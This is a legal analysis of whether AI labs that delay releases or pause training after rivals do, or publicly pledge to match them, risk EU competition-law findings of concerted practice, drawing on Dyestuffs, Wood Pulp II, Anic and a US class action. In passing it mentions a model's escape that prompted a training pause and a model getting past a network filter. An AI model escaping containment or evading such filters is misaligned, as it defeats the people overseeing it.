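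When a lab delays a release after news of a rival's delay, its motive matters less than one might expect. The news may have led it to rerun its own tests, or it may have stopped worrying about losing customers that month. The second reason is less admirable, but in either case the lab has adapted to what its rival was already doing. OpenAI's slowing of Astra is an easier case because it came four months after Anthropic's hold on Mythos Preview and OpenAI cited its own tests.

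If a lab delays a release after learning from the news that a rival has done so, an authority would have to show that the two coordinated to establish a concerted practice. It could look for earlier private contact, or argue that the rival meant its announcement as a message to competitors, which raises separate problems. It might also argue that the delays were too alike to be independent. If none of these arguments holds, the lab has nothing to distance itself from and does not need to object to the news report. It would do better to keep a dated record of how it learned of the delay and why it followed.

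### A private word and no answer

Suppose an executive of one lab mentions to an executive of the other, on a call about something else, that its new model will not launch until March. The listener says nothing about it.

The speaker has disclosed its future conduct to a competitor, which is the kind of contact that *Suiker Unie* forbids. The listener may also be liable because, according to the European Union's note, a concerted practice can arise when one firm discloses commercially sensitive information and the recipient neither distances itself nor reports the disclosure. The listener goes on selling its models, which is conduct on the market, and the law presumes that it uses what it heard. An authority would have a fair argument on all three elements, even though only one of the labs revealed anything.

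The listener might reply that it never accepted a proposal. It could cite *Bayer*, also in the University of Wrocław's collection. The drug company Bayer had cut its deliveries to wholesalers in France and Spain, who were reselling a heart medicine in Britain at a profit. The Commission treated this as an export ban that the wholesalers had agreed to. The Court rejected this, holding that a company's unilateral policy does not become an agreement just because the other side keeps dealing with it. Tacit acceptance requires an express or implied invitation to pursue the goal jointly. It is hard to read "We are waiting until March" as an invitation, but much easier to read "we would wait if others did" as one. However, *Bayer* concerned agreements between a supplier and its customers. Between competitors, disclosure may be enough for a concerted practice without any invitation.

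The listener has a better chance of showing that the date was not sensitive, for example because the rival had already published it. It could also dispute the causal link with board minutes from before the call that record its own launch date. These would show that the call did not influence the original decision. They would not rule out an effect on later decisions, including a decision to keep that date.

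To distance itself, the lab should tell the caller promptly, and preferably in writing, that it does not want such information. It could also report the call to an authority. A private memo to its own staff would fail, as Hüls's mental reservations did, because the rival would not know of it. Objecting only to another third party would probably fail too, because the lab knows who called. The Lithuanian agencies could complain to the administrator because they did not know who the other recipients were.

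Launching on schedule is weaker evidence against coordination than it looks. It resembles giving discounts above the cap, but a single launch is hardly systematic. A lab that launches when it knows its rival will not may also be using the information it was given.

### Weeks of talks, then separate decisions

The third case partly resembles the joint work that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026, though the content of that work is not public. Suppose labs talk for weeks about the pace of development, and each lab's leadership then meets separately and decides to delay a model.

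The labs were clearly in contact, but whether this amounted to concertation is disputed and depends on what they discussed. If they told each other which models they would hold, for how long or on what conditions, voting separately afterwards would not restore their independence. Anic also said that it had decided alone. The presumption would be stronger here than after a single call because the contact was regular. Under *Anic*, a firm that contributes to a common infringement may also be responsible for what the others do as part of it, if it knew of their conduct, or could reasonably have foreseen it, and accepted the risk. A lab that delayed nothing might therefore be responsible for the others' delays.

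The labs would have more room to contest the causal link, and an authority would have to examine each measure separately. OpenAI's September pause in training helps the defence because a model's escape explains very well why it began. The escape explains less well why the pause lasted until 1 October, so the presumption might still matter for its length if the labs had discussed how long such pauses should last. Anthropic's description of its November measures as unilateral is relevant to whether it made a bargain, but a company can make a unilateral decision with a rival's plans in mind. Nothing in the public record shows that Anthropic had been told of a rival's plans.

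During the talks, distancing would mean objecting as soon as someone brings up launch plans, having the minutes record the objection, and leaving if the subject continues. A lab that stays silent and decides to ignore what it hears is in the same position as Hüls. Leaving late can still shorten the infringement and reduce the fine. Anic had stopped going to the regular meetings by mid-1982, and its infringement ended that October. The lower court reduced its fine from 750,000 to 450,000 ecus (the predecessor of the euro), partly because Anic had taken part for a shorter time than the Commission had found.

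### Talks that concern only safety

The labs could reply that the Court's rule forbids contact about conduct on the market, and that much of what safety researchers discuss does not concern such conduct. Researchers can compare ways to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, or explain how a model got past a network filter, without telling a competitor anything about a launch. The European Union's note supports this reply, since it treats regulatory matters and technical issues relevant to an industry in general as usually not commercially sensitive. *Hüls* also supports it, since the firm there had to explain its presence because the meetings, unlike a workshop on containing dangerous models, were manifestly anti-competitive.

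This seems right for much safety work, but less convincing when the subject is pace. The Dutch operators also said that their meeting had a legitimate purpose, and they discussed dealers' commissions, which were one step removed from the prices customers paid. The parties' intention is not an essential part of the test, although a court may take it into account. Commercially sensitive information includes anything not already known that is likely to reduce uncertainty about how rivals will compete, and the European Union rejects in its note any fixed level of detail below which information is harmless. The labs are rarely more than a few months apart, by Amodei's account, so a launch date is probably important enough to count. A pause in training is further from the market, but it can still reveal when the next product will be ready.

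Some safety information is hard to separate from launch plans. Suppose one lab tells another that its new model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. If the first lab's published policy forbids release at that level until new safeguards are in place, the second lab learns from this technical finding that a delay is likely. It is unclear how a court would treat such a disclosure. A cautious lab would describe the hazard and how to test for it, without identifying the model or its planned launch date.

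## When parallel conduct proves coordination

If two labs hold back similar models within days of each other and investigators find no call, message or meeting between them, an authority can still try to infer contact from the delays. The delays would be parallel conduct, which means similar behaviour by competitors at about the same time, whatever its cause. The Court of Justice accepts that parallel conduct can be evidence of a concerted practice. It relied on such evidence against dye makers in 1972, but by 1993 it required much stronger proof, which benefited a group of wood pulp producers.

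### Dyestuffs: three price rises and a meeting in Basel

The makers of dyes raised their prices three times in four years:

- January 1964. On 7 January the Italian branch of the Swiss firm Ciba announced a 15% rise on most aniline dyes and applied it at once. The other producers in Italy followed within two or three days. On 9 January ICI made the same rise in the Netherlands, and Bayer in Belgium and Luxembourg.
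- January 1965. BASF announced further rises on 14 October 1964, Bayer on 30 October and Cassella on 5 November. Almost all the producers applied them on 1 January, extending the 15% rise to Germany and adding 10% to the products left out a year earlier.
- October 1967. At a meeting in Basel on 19 August, Geigy announced that it would charge 8% more from 16 October. Bayer and the French firm Francolor said they were considering a rise too. From mid-September the producers announced 8% (12% in France), nearly all for the same date.

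The Commission fined ten dye producers. In their appeals, they gave ordinary business reasons for their identical price rises. ICI told the European Court of Justice that each firm made too many dyes to raise prices product by product, and that the rises were identical because everyone followed a price leader. Francolor argued that a price freeze in France had put it under financial pressure, giving it its own reason to match its competitors' prices.

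The European Court of Justice used the same reasoning in ICI's case and in *SA française des matières colorantes (Francolor) v Commission of the European Communities* (1972). Parallel behaviour may be strong evidence of a concerted practice if it leads to conditions of competition that are not normal for the market, but it is not itself a concerted practice. The Court added that it had to consider the evidence as a whole.

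About ten producers supplied 80% of the dye market. The Court thought they were powerful and numerous enough that some might well have stayed out of a price rise to win customers from the rest. Europe was in effect five national markets with different price levels, and each firm made more than a thousand dyes. The Court found it "hardly conceivable" that the firms had spontaneously chosen to raise prices at the same time, in the same countries and on the same range of products.

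In 1965 ACNA, the main Italian producer, refused to raise its prices in Italy, so the others dropped their own increase there. The Court thought this tended to confirm that they had acted in concert. That inference is odd, because a firm deciding alone also has a good reason not to charge more when the largest local seller will not.

The only meeting in the judgment was the one in Basel, three and a half years after the first rise. For the 1964 rise, the Court relied mainly on speed and uniformity, but it treated the three rises as connected and saw "progressive cooperation" in them. If an authority could prove that labs had discussed one delay, an earlier delay that looked innocent by itself might look like part of a series.

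### Wood Pulp II: the experts' explanation

The leading case on proof is now the European Court of Justice's *A. Ahlström Osakeyhtiö and others v Commission of the European Communities* (1993), which lawyers call *Wood Pulp II*. The Commission had found that forty wood pulp producers, most of them North American or Nordic, and three of their associations had coordinated on prices. It fined 36 of them between 50,000 and 500,000 ecus each. From 1975 to 1981 the producers had announced their prices every quarter, at nearly the same time and often at the same level.

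The Commission inferred that two producers had coordinated if they announced the same price for the same quarter. It also had telexes and other documents about contacts between some of the firms. When the Court asked which producers and periods each document concerned, the Commission replied that the documents supported its case against all the producers for the entire period. The identity of the participants is part of the infringement, and the Commission could not establish it from the documents, so the Court excluded them.

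That left only the parallel conduct. The Court looked for "a firm, precise and consistent body of evidence" and held that parallel conduct proves concertation only if concertation is the sole plausible explanation for it. It asked two experts to study the market. They had an answer to each point that had made the Commission suspicious:

- The quarterly announcements. Paper makers had asked for them after the Second World War, because pulp made up 50% to 75% of the cost of paper and they wanted to know their costs early. The announced price was a ceiling, and a buyer could negotiate a lower one.
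- The nearly simultaneous dates. Buyers dealt with several producers and told each of them what the others were asking. Some producers bought pulp themselves, and several shared the same agents. News of a price spread within days, if not hours.
- The identical prices. Each kind of pulp had few sellers and few buyers. A producer that raised its price alone expected to lose customers, because the others would not follow. If it cut its price, the others would follow, provided they had spare capacity, and everyone would earn less because total demand barely responded to price.

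The experts could also explain some of the price movements. Sweden, for instance, had given producers a tax rebate for building up stocks. When the rebate ended, supply rose steeply while demand stayed flat, and the price collapsed in 1977.

Some facts were hard to reconcile with a cartel. Producers outside the alleged group supplied 40% of the pulp used in the Community. The Commission said it had not pursued them because they were only "followers", but they had announced the same prices as the firms it fined, and it had treated those matching prices as proof of collusion. Market shares had also shifted over the years, which suggested that the producers were competing and had no quotas.

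The experts thought the normal working of the market was a more plausible explanation for the parallel conduct than concertation. The Court needed only to conclude that concertation was not the only plausible explanation, and it annulled the finding of general concertation on announced prices on that ground.

The two judgments are hard to reconcile. In 1972 the Court rejected oligopoly (a market with few sellers) as an explanation in an industry with about ten sellers, but in 1993 it accepted that explanation in an industry with more than fifty. The Basel meeting accounts for some of the difference, as does the experts' division of the pulp market into small groups of sellers and buyers. But the Court also made the test stricter. In 1972 it asked whether the conduct was abnormal for the market, and in 1993 it asked whether anything except concertation could plausibly explain it. A 1995 judgment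 on the legal database Lexploria repeats the 1993 test, and in 2026 the European Union presented it to the OECD as current law.

The later test is clearly better for the labs. There are few leading AI developers, they watch one another closely, and their launches are public, so a court-appointed expert could easily describe a market in which firms react to each other without communicating.

### What an alternative explanation has to do

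A firm does not have to prove that its innocent explanation is true. The European Court of Justice had already taken that position in *CRAM and Rheinzink / Commission* (1984), a case about rolled zinc. Quimbee's summary for law students, *Compagnie Royale Asturienne Des Mines SA and Rheinzink GmbH v. Commission*, sets out the facts. CRAM and Rheinzink charged more for zinc in Germany than in Belgium. Both sold to Schiltz, a Belgian company that was supposed to send the zinc to Egypt. Schiltz instead relabelled it and sent it to Germany, where it undercut other importers.

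On 21 October 1976 CRAM suspended its deliveries to Schiltz, and by the end of the month Rheinzink had stopped too. The European Commission's *Rolled zinc products and zinc alloys* (1982) found that the two had acted in concert to protect the German market. CRAM replied that Schiltz had paid late or not at all, including for the last shipment.

The Court annulled the Commission's finding of concerted action, which rested on the reasoning that nothing else could explain the facts. The Court held that firms facing such a case need only prove circumstances that put the facts in a different light and allow another explanation.

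The firms still have to prove those circumstances. CRAM could point to unpaid bills, and a lab would need evidence as concrete, such as a test report or a letter from an insurer. But the explanation does not have to cover both firms. A debt owed to CRAM is no reason for Rheinzink to stop selling, but it removes the inference that the two must have decided together. Likewise, a lab can rely on its data centre being full even if its rival delayed for some other reason.

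Quimbee also mentions that, a few days after CRAM stopped its deliveries, Rheinzink told CRAM about its plan to lower its German prices. This could not have caused CRAM's decision, which came first, and there was no evidence that CRAM changed its own prices in response. (Telling a competitor about a planned price cut is risky regardless of what happened to Schiltz.) An authority that finds a message between two labs should therefore check its date and subject before treating it as proof that they coordinated.

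### When there is evidence of contact

The test of whether coordination is the only plausible explanation applies when an authority has no evidence except the parallel conduct. In *Wood Pulp II*, the Court treated some of the same producers very differently where the authority also had documents.

A group of American producers belonged to an export association, KEA. Its policy statement provided for meetings where members would unanimously set "recommended prices", and members who wanted to charge a different price had to notify the group's manager in advance. The Court called it "self-evident" that they had concerted on announced prices. The members objected that they had not always kept to the recommended price, but the Court took this as an admission that they sometimes had.

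The Court also rejected the defence of Finncell, the joint sales organisation of most of the Finnish producers. Finncell had attended meetings where competitors exchanged prices, and the Commission had minutes, letters and internal notes as evidence. Finncell argued that it had set its prices before the meetings, but the Court considered this irrelevant because the Commission's complaint also covered a producer that fixed its prices in advance and then imposed them on its competitors.

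When documents show contact between firms, the firms can no longer defend themselves just by explaining how market conditions could have produced their parallel conduct. They have to challenge the documents or show that the contact concerned something else. If they cannot, the presumption from *Anic* and *Hüls* applies.

For the labs, the change probably comes in late summer 2026. No contact is on record about the earlier steps on Mythos Preview and Astra, but by mid-September the labs' joint talks were under way. An authority examining a later delay would start with those talks and try not to rely on parallel conduct at all. It would still have to establish what the talks covered. A general claim that the labs were in touch that autumn would be about as specific as the Commission's telexes, which the Court rejected.

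### Holds with no known contact

When there is no known contact between the labs, the argument is about what explains their parallel conduct. Six explanations for a release hold seem realistic, and each would leave a different kind of evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A shared incident | Dated incident reports; proof that the second lab had the same weakness; a hold that ends once it is fixed | The second lab had no such weakness, or had known about it for months |
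| The same evaluation results | Test logs older than the rival's announcement; a result above a threshold the lab had already published | The lab had released an earlier model with similar results |
| The same legal duty | The text of the duty and the date it took effect; letters from a regulator | Other labs under the same duty launched on time |
| Fear of liability | Lawyers' advice; an insurer's refusal of cover; a new lawsuit over a similar product | The lab went on selling an equally dangerous model |
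| Reputation | Board papers about how customers reacted to the rival's hold; contracts that depend on a safety record | The lab kept the hold secret |
| A commercial reason, such as scarce computing power | Capacity forecasts; waiting lists; closed sign-ups | Idle machines |

Some of these explanations account for the decision to hold much better than for its details. The same alarming test result at two labs would explain why both wait, but not why both wait exactly 23 days and exempt the same three customers. The dye makers similarly had to explain why the percentages, the dates and the product range all matched.

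Following a competitor quickly should be less suspicious when a lab delays a release than when a firm raises prices. In *Dyestuffs* the Court doubted that firms could copy a price rise in the Netherlands and Belgium within two or three days without arranging it beforehand. Raising prices across a large product range takes preparation, whereas a lab can postpone a launch with one decision, and it has a good reason to hurry if it has just heard of a hazard. The four days between the two hypothetical labs' delays would therefore be very weak evidence of coordination.

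A shortage of computing power could plausibly explain a delayed release, and OpenAI's closing of its $200 plan to new subscribers shows that capacity was short in September. But this explanation is awkward for a lab that has told the public it waited for safety. Such a lab might avoid a finding of coordination by admitting that its safety announcement was partly for show.

Compared with the conduct in these cases, the labs' conduct in 2026 is barely parallel. Their holds and pauses were mostly months apart, concerned different stages of development and followed different events. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks, the same length as the wait before internal use that Anthropic adopted in November. But these are different measures, and two weeks is a common period to choose without coordinating.

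An authority's best evidence may be the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which the labs' own employees wrote. It made much the same point as Axios, which described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma: everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down, but a lab that slows down alone risks commercial defeat. If slowing down alone is too risky for any lab and two slow down at the same time, an authority could argue that they must have arranged it. But OpenAI did pause alone after the Hugging Face incident, which weakens this argument. The reasons to stop sometimes outweighed the pressure to continue, so the argument depends on how strong each was.

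### A worked example

A simple game shows when a lab would copy a rival's hold without any contact between them. Two labs each have a finished model with the same hazard, and releasing it costs a lab 4 in expected liability. If one lab releases while the other holds, the releasing lab gains customers worth 3 and ends up with 3 − 4 = −1. The lab that holds ends up with −5, assuming it loses those customers and another 2 because some of them build their products around the rival's model. If both release, neither gains customers and each ends up with −4. If both hold, each ends up with 0.

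| One lab's payoff | Rival holds | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| It holds | 0 | −5 |
| It releases | −1 | −4 |

If the rival holds, a lab gets 0 by holding and −1 by releasing, so it should hold. Once the first lab has announced its delay, the second has every reason to follow even without private contact or a promise, so two sensible firms would both hold without coordinating.

The first lab takes a greater risk than the second, because if it holds and the rival releases, it would have done better to release too (−4 against −5). Let p be the probability that the rival will hold. Holding is then worth −5(1 − p) and releasing −p − 4(1 − p), so holding is better if p is above one half. The first lab therefore has to be reasonably confident that its rival will hold, or be able to count on reversing its own hold quickly. Knowing that the rival's model has the same hazard could give it that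 confidence. A private assurance from the rival could too, but would be unlawful. An authority might do well to examine the first lab's decision more closely than the second's, although the second lab is the one that seems to be copying.

Now suppose the customers are worth 6. Releasing alone yields 6 − 4 = 2, which is better than the 0 from holding. If the rival releases, a lab loses 8 by holding but only 4 by releasing. Each lab therefore does better by releasing whatever the other does, so both release and end up with −4, although both would have been better off if both had held. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios referred to. If two labs in this position nevertheless hold, their immediate interests do not explain it, and it is fair to look for another explanation.

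A secret understanding might explain the parallel delays, but so might repeated interaction, since each lab will have another model ready in a few months. Suppose each lab delays release as long as the other does, and stops delaying in all later rounds once the other has released first. A lab that releases first gains 2 now and loses 4 in every later round. If it values a payoff in the next round at a fraction d of the same payoff today, its total gain from releasing first is 2 − 4d/(1 − d), which is negative whenever d is above one third and equals −34 at d = 0.9. So even fairly impatient labs would keep delaying, provided they can see each other's launches and neither knows of a last round.

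Reputation could have the same effect. If a lab would lose trust worth 3 by releasing a dangerous model while its rival waits, its gain of 2 becomes a loss of 1, so it again does best to hold when its rival holds.

An authority therefore could not win just by showing that a hold was unprofitable in the short run, and a lab could not win just by drawing a table. The numbers here are invented, and in a real case the parties would dispute whether the expected liability was closer to 4 or to 1. Internal risk estimates made before the rival's announcement would be better evidence than any economist's later reconstruction. The repeated game also does not explain how the labs came to expect the same thing of each other. They may have worked it out by watching each other, or someone may have told them.

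### The objection from economics

If a lab holds back a release only because its rival would otherwise release next time, economists call this tacit collusion. Firms reach the result of a cartel by anticipating each other's reactions, without communicating. In *Wood Pulp II*, the experts described similar behaviour: no producer cut its price, because each knew that the others would follow. The Court accepted this explanation as a defence to the charge of coordination.

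Many economists find the rule requiring proof of contact between sellers unsatisfactory. A customer who pays too much, or waits too long for a better model, is harmed just as much if the sellers never spoke. Tacit collusion is also easiest when a few sellers can observe each other well, so the rule is weakest in the markets where customers most need protection. In 1969 the American legal scholar Richard Posner argued that the law should treat tacit collusion as a form of agreement and punish it.

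The usual reply goes back to Donald Turner, who asked in 1962 what a court could order such firms to do. A court can forbid them to meet or exchange plans, but it cannot sensibly order a firm to set prices as if it did not know how its rivals would react, because no competent manager could obey. EU law likewise allows firms to adapt intelligently to the conduct they expect from rivals. Posner answered that fines might deter tacit collusion without a detailed order. But a firm would still need to know what it should have done instead.

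The Commission can also block a merger that would make tacit collusion easier, and in rare cases it can treat several firms as jointly dominant under Article 102. Neither power is much use against two labs that have not merged and have only delayed their releases.

Turner's question is even harder to answer for a release hold than for a price. A pulp producer ordered to ignore its rivals would perhaps have sold pulp more cheaply. A lab under the same order might have to launch a model that it had found dangerous in its own tests, on the ground that it would have launched it if its rival had not been waiting too.

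## Announcing a delay, or an intention to match one, in public

A lab can lawfully postpone a model because it read about a rival's delay, unless the two coordinated. An authority with no emails or meetings as evidence might argue that the announcement itself was the coordination, because the first lab meant its rival to read it. Such an announcement would be signalling, which means telling rivals, privately or in public, what one will do or would like them to do. An investigator could start with the leading labs' blogs, since these labs have published a lot about slowing down.

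### From pulp prices to earnings calls

The oldest precedent, *Wood Pulp II*, favours the labs. The Commission argued that the pulp producers' quarterly price announcements proved earlier contact between them, and that the system of announcements was illegal in itself because it let every producer know what the others would charge. The Court of Justice rejected both arguments. The announcements did not prove earlier contact, because the market offered another explanation for them. The system was not illegal in itself, because announcing prices to customers was a way of acting on the market and left each producer as uncertain as before about how the others would respond.

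The Court paid more attention to the risk a producer took by making an announcement than to what the other producers learned from it. A lab that announces a hold and begins it the same day takes a similar risk, because it gives up sales without knowing whether its rival will launch.

The European Commission has since become stricter. In its Horizontal Guidelines, it accepts that information published for legitimate reasons is usually not commercially sensitive, but adds that companies in normal competition have no incentive to publish sensitive information, so doing so may raise the question of whether they are really competing. A wish to inform investors or the general public does not excuse disclosures that a competitive company would keep from its rivals. A website post, a speech or a newspaper interview can therefore form part of a concerted practice if it signals future conduct or gives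 rivals a focal point (an obvious choice they can converge on without discussion).

The Commission is particularly concerned when a company indicates what it would like its competitors to do, or how it would react to them. If a company publicly urged its competitors to join it in cutting sales or capacity, the Commission would expect much the same harm as from a private message, unless someone could show that the information benefits customers. A benefit to the company, its competitors or its investors is not enough, because all of them tend to profit from collusion.

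The Commission illustrates the difference with petrol stations. A station that displays its current price helps drivers compare, even though competitors can see it too. A company that talks about what it may charge later gives customers nothing to rely on and mostly informs its competitors.

The best-known case of this type is *Container Shipping*, which ended in 2016. Fourteen shipping lines had regularly announced price increases several weeks ahead, giving the amount, route and date. The announcements gave only the increase, not the total price, and did not bind the lines. The Commission was concerned that the lines were using them to find out whether the others would follow. Without admitting an infringement, the lines promised to stop publishing increases alone. Any price they announced would show its main components, bind them as a maximum, and come no more than 31 days before it took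 effect, when customers were usually starting to book. The Commission made these commitments binding for three years without deciding whether the lines had broken the law.

A lab following this model would announce a hold once it had decided on one, name the product and the customers affected, and avoid discussing possible delays months ahead. The promise of a maximum price is harder to copy. It protected customers from paying more than they expected, so the nearest equivalent would be a promise to release the product by a certain date. A lab waiting for its safeguards to improve may be unable to make that promise.

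In January 2024 the Commission inspected several tyre makers because it suspected them of coordinating prices, partly through public communications. It had studied what their executives said when discussing results with investors on earnings calls. Michelin challenged the inspection decision. In July 2025 the General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled the decision for one period because the Commission's grounds for suspicion were too weak, but upheld the rest. Public statements can therefore help to justify a search of a company's offices, but the court did not decide whether the tyre makers colluded.

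The tyre makers are unlikely to be the last companies investigated over their public statements. The European Union told the OECD in June 2026 that the Commission's competition department was investigating exchanges that reveal commercial strategy through public channels, such as earnings calls and press releases.

None of this overrules *Wood Pulp II*, because the Horizontal Guidelines do not bind the Court, *Container Shipping* ended without a finding, and the tyre ruling concerned only the grounds for a search. A lab accused solely on the basis of its public statements would have good reason to lead its defence with the 1993 judgment. But the pulp buyers had asked for the announcements and used them to plan their costs, and it would be harder to argue that customers had asked for an essay on the pace of AI development or used it in that way.

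### Announcements in order of risk

No court has ranked safety announcements, but the Commission's criteria suggest an order. From the safest to the riskiest, it would probably be:

1. A hold already in force, with reasons that customers can use. Anthropic's limits on Claude Mythos Preview are a good example. Businesses learned that they could not simply buy access, and software makers learned what such a model could do to their products. Competitors learned about it too, but only after Anthropic had made its decision.
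2. A hold that will begin later. "We will not release this model before March" helps a customer decide whether to renew an existing contract. "We may have to slow down next year" helps hardly anyone except competitors, and commits the lab to nothing.
3. A call on rivals to slow down. This tells competitors what the lab would like them to do, which is one of the two signals that worry the Commission. The risk is low if the lab is really asking for legislation. It is higher if the lab addresses its competitors directly, as OpenAI's leaders did in November when they described a commitment that every frontier lab should be willing to make.
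4. A conditional pledge, such as "we will pause if others do". It contains both signals, since it tells rivals what the lab wants and how it would react.
5. A rival's public reply that it will do the same. Until then, one company has talked and the rest have listened. A public "so will we" is fairly good evidence that a competitor has accepted what the first company disclosed.

A statement's details can change its place on the list. Anthropic's announcement that it would delay pretraining until January was about its own decision, which was already in effect. But very few customers plan around the start of pretraining, while a competitor can use the date to estimate when Anthropic's next model will be ready. Judged by who benefits, announcing the delay was riskier than announcing the restrictions on Mythos Preview.

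The Commission is also more suspicious if a market has few competitors, if it is hard for new ones to enter, and if companies continuously publish information of no apparent use to consumers, such as their research costs. There are few developers at the frontier of AI, and training a leading model is very expensive.

Publishing information does not make it safe to discuss in private. If a lab announces a hold and its chief executive then phones a competitor to explain how long it will really last, the call is a new exchange of information. Even a comment on published figures can be a problem if it indicates what the companies should do together.

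### What a conditional pledge changes

The two-lab example shows why the Commission singles out statements about how a company would react. In the version where a lab that releases alone wins customers worth 3, the first lab should hold only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to hold too. If it puts the probability at 40%, it expects −3 from holding and −2.8 from releasing, so it releases.

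Now the rival publishes a pledge to match any hold, and the first lab raises its estimate of the chance that the rival will hold to 60%. Holding is now worth −2 to the first lab and releasing −2.2, so it holds. The labs have had no private contact, but the pledge has removed some of the risk that made the first lab want to launch. In *Wood Pulp II* the company making the announcement still bore that risk, whereas a lab that says it will wait only if others wait bears much less of it.

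If the customers are worth 6, each lab would normally release regardless of what the other does. A pledge could change this too. Suppose a lab promises to hold until its rival releases, and then to release immediately. The rival can no longer expect to gain 2 by releasing alone. It gets 0 if both hold and close to −4 if both release, so it holds.

The lab that made the promise would itself gain 2 by breaking it, so its rival has little reason to believe it. Something else has to make the promise credible, such as the lab's reputation or outside inspection. This helps explain why Anthropic made its own pledge conditional on verification. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, an analysis of American law, that Anthropic wanted each lab to be able to check that the others had actually stopped.

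Verification makes the pledge more worrying to a competition authority. According to the Commission, collusion depends on rewarding companies that cooperate and punishing those that do not, and companies can do this only if they can see what the others are doing. Under a conditional pledge to hold a release, a lab rewards the others by waiting if they wait and punishes them by resuming if they do not. The Commission is wary of arrangements that let labs trust one another's pauses, which is the trust safety advocates want.

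Publishing the pledge does not by itself make it a concerted practice. If no lab responds or slows down, there is no meeting of minds and no resulting conduct on the market. Article 101 prohibits coordination but does not mention unsuccessful attempts at it. The legal risk arises later, when a second lab slows down and the first does what it promised.

At that point the pledge could be evidence for either side. The first lab would say that it had published the pledge months earlier, learned from the news that its rival had slowed down, and acted on the pledge without any private contact. This is a plausible alternative explanation of the kind that the Court accepted in *Wood Pulp II*. An authority could reply that the pledge was an offer, that the rival accepted it by slowing down, and that the pledge therefore proves the coordination. The outcome would probably depend on whether the rival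 slowed down in response to the pledge or for a reason of its own, such as a dangerous test result.

### The exchange of September 2026

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on 12 September, the day he published it. The exchange included a call on rivals, some unilateral commitments and replies, so it covers most of the items listed above. The Commission's criteria lead to different conclusions for each part.

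Customers benefit somewhat from the commitment to embedded evaluators, because outsiders with access to a lab can give some assurance about what it is selling. It is less clear how a subscriber could use the news that four executives favour slower progress. An authority would also quote Amodei's remark that a coordinated strategy would give developers more time without making them lose commercial advantage, which describes a benefit to the companies.

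The labs would answer that the main beneficiary is the public. If an AI system helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the victims may never have been the lab's customers. The Commission's test compares customers with companies, competitors and investors, but leaves out people outside the market. This makes sense for freight rates, which matter mostly to those who pay them, but less sense for a warning about a dangerous product. A court might well give the public interest more weight than the wording of the Horizontal Guidelines suggests.

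The Commission thinks announcements are less likely to help customers if they concern things that may never happen and do not bind the company. The labs' statements about slowing down fit that description. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promised customers anything about pace, although Anthropic did commit itself on evaluators without waiting for anyone, and OpenAI matched that commitment.

An authority would find it hardest to show that the exchange reduced uncertainty about timing. Nobody named a model or a date, so a competitor who read the whole exchange on 12 September would still not have known when OpenAI's next model would go on sale, or whether Google would delay anything. The announcements were vague, and the Commission regards announcements as a problem particularly when they are specific.

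An authority could reply that a lab has less reason to hurry a launch if it believes that all its main competitors want to slow down, even if it does not know by how much. This argument has some merit, because EU law sets no minimum level of detail. But it would be bold to bring a case on that basis alone. Musk's reply is even weaker evidence, since "Dario is right" reveals nothing about his own company's plans.

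The private talks that Lehane confirmed three days later make the exchange look more serious. The Commission warns that companies can use public announcements to carry out or monitor an existing arrangement. If the talks covered only safety tests, the public statements were probably what they appeared to be. If they covered the pace of releases, an authority might treat the essay and the replies as part of a concerted practice that began in private. It would then not need to prove that the public statements broke the law by themselves.

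Altman had also talked to his staff about a possible voluntary pause with other labs, and the press reported the remark before Amodei's essay appeared. According to the Commission, a company can be liable when a third party passes its information to competitors if the company intended the disclosure, or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. It is debatable whether employees count as third parties here, but the chief executive of a company that reporters follow so closely can hardly expect a staff meeting to stay private.

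### Public debate, lobbying and silence

The main objection to treating such statements as signals is that they are also political speech. Whether AI development should slow down is a public controversy, and lab leaders know more about it than almost anyone. Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression, and courts must interpret Article 101 consistently with the Charter. The Charter allows proportionate restrictions provided for by law, so it gives companies no general immunity for what they say in public. But a judge would probably want better evidence to condemn an essay on AI policy than to condemn a list of planned freight rate increases.

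Lobbying is easier to defend. Competitors may generally share policy information, and the Commission mentions industry-wide lobbying as a possible use for it. A lab may therefore ask, alone or with its competitors, for a law that would slow every developer. The employees' petition in July was mostly a request of this kind. A lab goes beyond lobbying when it also says what it will do in the meantime if its competitors do the same.

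The Commission's own example fits safety announcements poorly. In it, everyone in an industry knows that the cost of supplies is rising. Competitors may mention this in public, but may not say how each intends to respond. Applied literally to AI, this would let a lab say that new models can break into computers, but not that it would delay its own in response. That would be strange, because a company's response to higher costs is of little use to customers until it becomes a price, while its response to a hazard is often the first thing customers and the public want to know.

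A strict rule could also make labs say less. Their lawyers might advise them to delay a model without explanation, or to keep quiet about the hazard. Outsiders would then find it harder to judge whether a delay was about safety. If the executives still wanted to coordinate, they would have to do it in private, which is worse for competition.

Labs can avoid much of this risk by wording their announcements carefully. They can describe the hazard, announce a decision once they have made it, explain what would have to change before release, and ask governments to act. They would mainly have to leave out any statement that makes their own conduct conditional on their competitors'. Yet Felstead argues that a single lab's pause would accomplish little, and that an effective pause has to be collective and verifiable. On that view, the conditional statement is the most important one to publish.

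A company that receives sensitive information in a meeting can object on the spot. It is much less clear how a lab that only reads a competitor's public essay should distance itself from it, or whether it has to. The Commission applies its presumption to information that a company receives from a competitor "during a meeting or other contact". Treating everyone who reads a newspaper as having been in contact with the person it quotes would be a very broad reading of those words, and would leave little of the freedom to adapt intelligently.

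Silence should therefore be safe for a lab that had no other dealings with the author. It is less safe for a lab that was already in talks with the author about pace, because an authority could read the essay as a continuation of those talks.

A public answer also carries risks. A lab that replies that it will not slow down rejects the proposal, but also tells every competitor its plans. The better reply describes how the lab makes decisions without revealing what it will decide. The lab can say that it sets its own release dates, does not want to receive anyone else's, and will comment on proposals for legislation.

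### Buist v. Anthropic

The same exchange is already before a court in the United States. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's company) and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California, in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that they live in Florida and California and pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They want to represent all paying US subscribers. Stan reports that they are asking for an injunction and treble damages (three times their proven loss).

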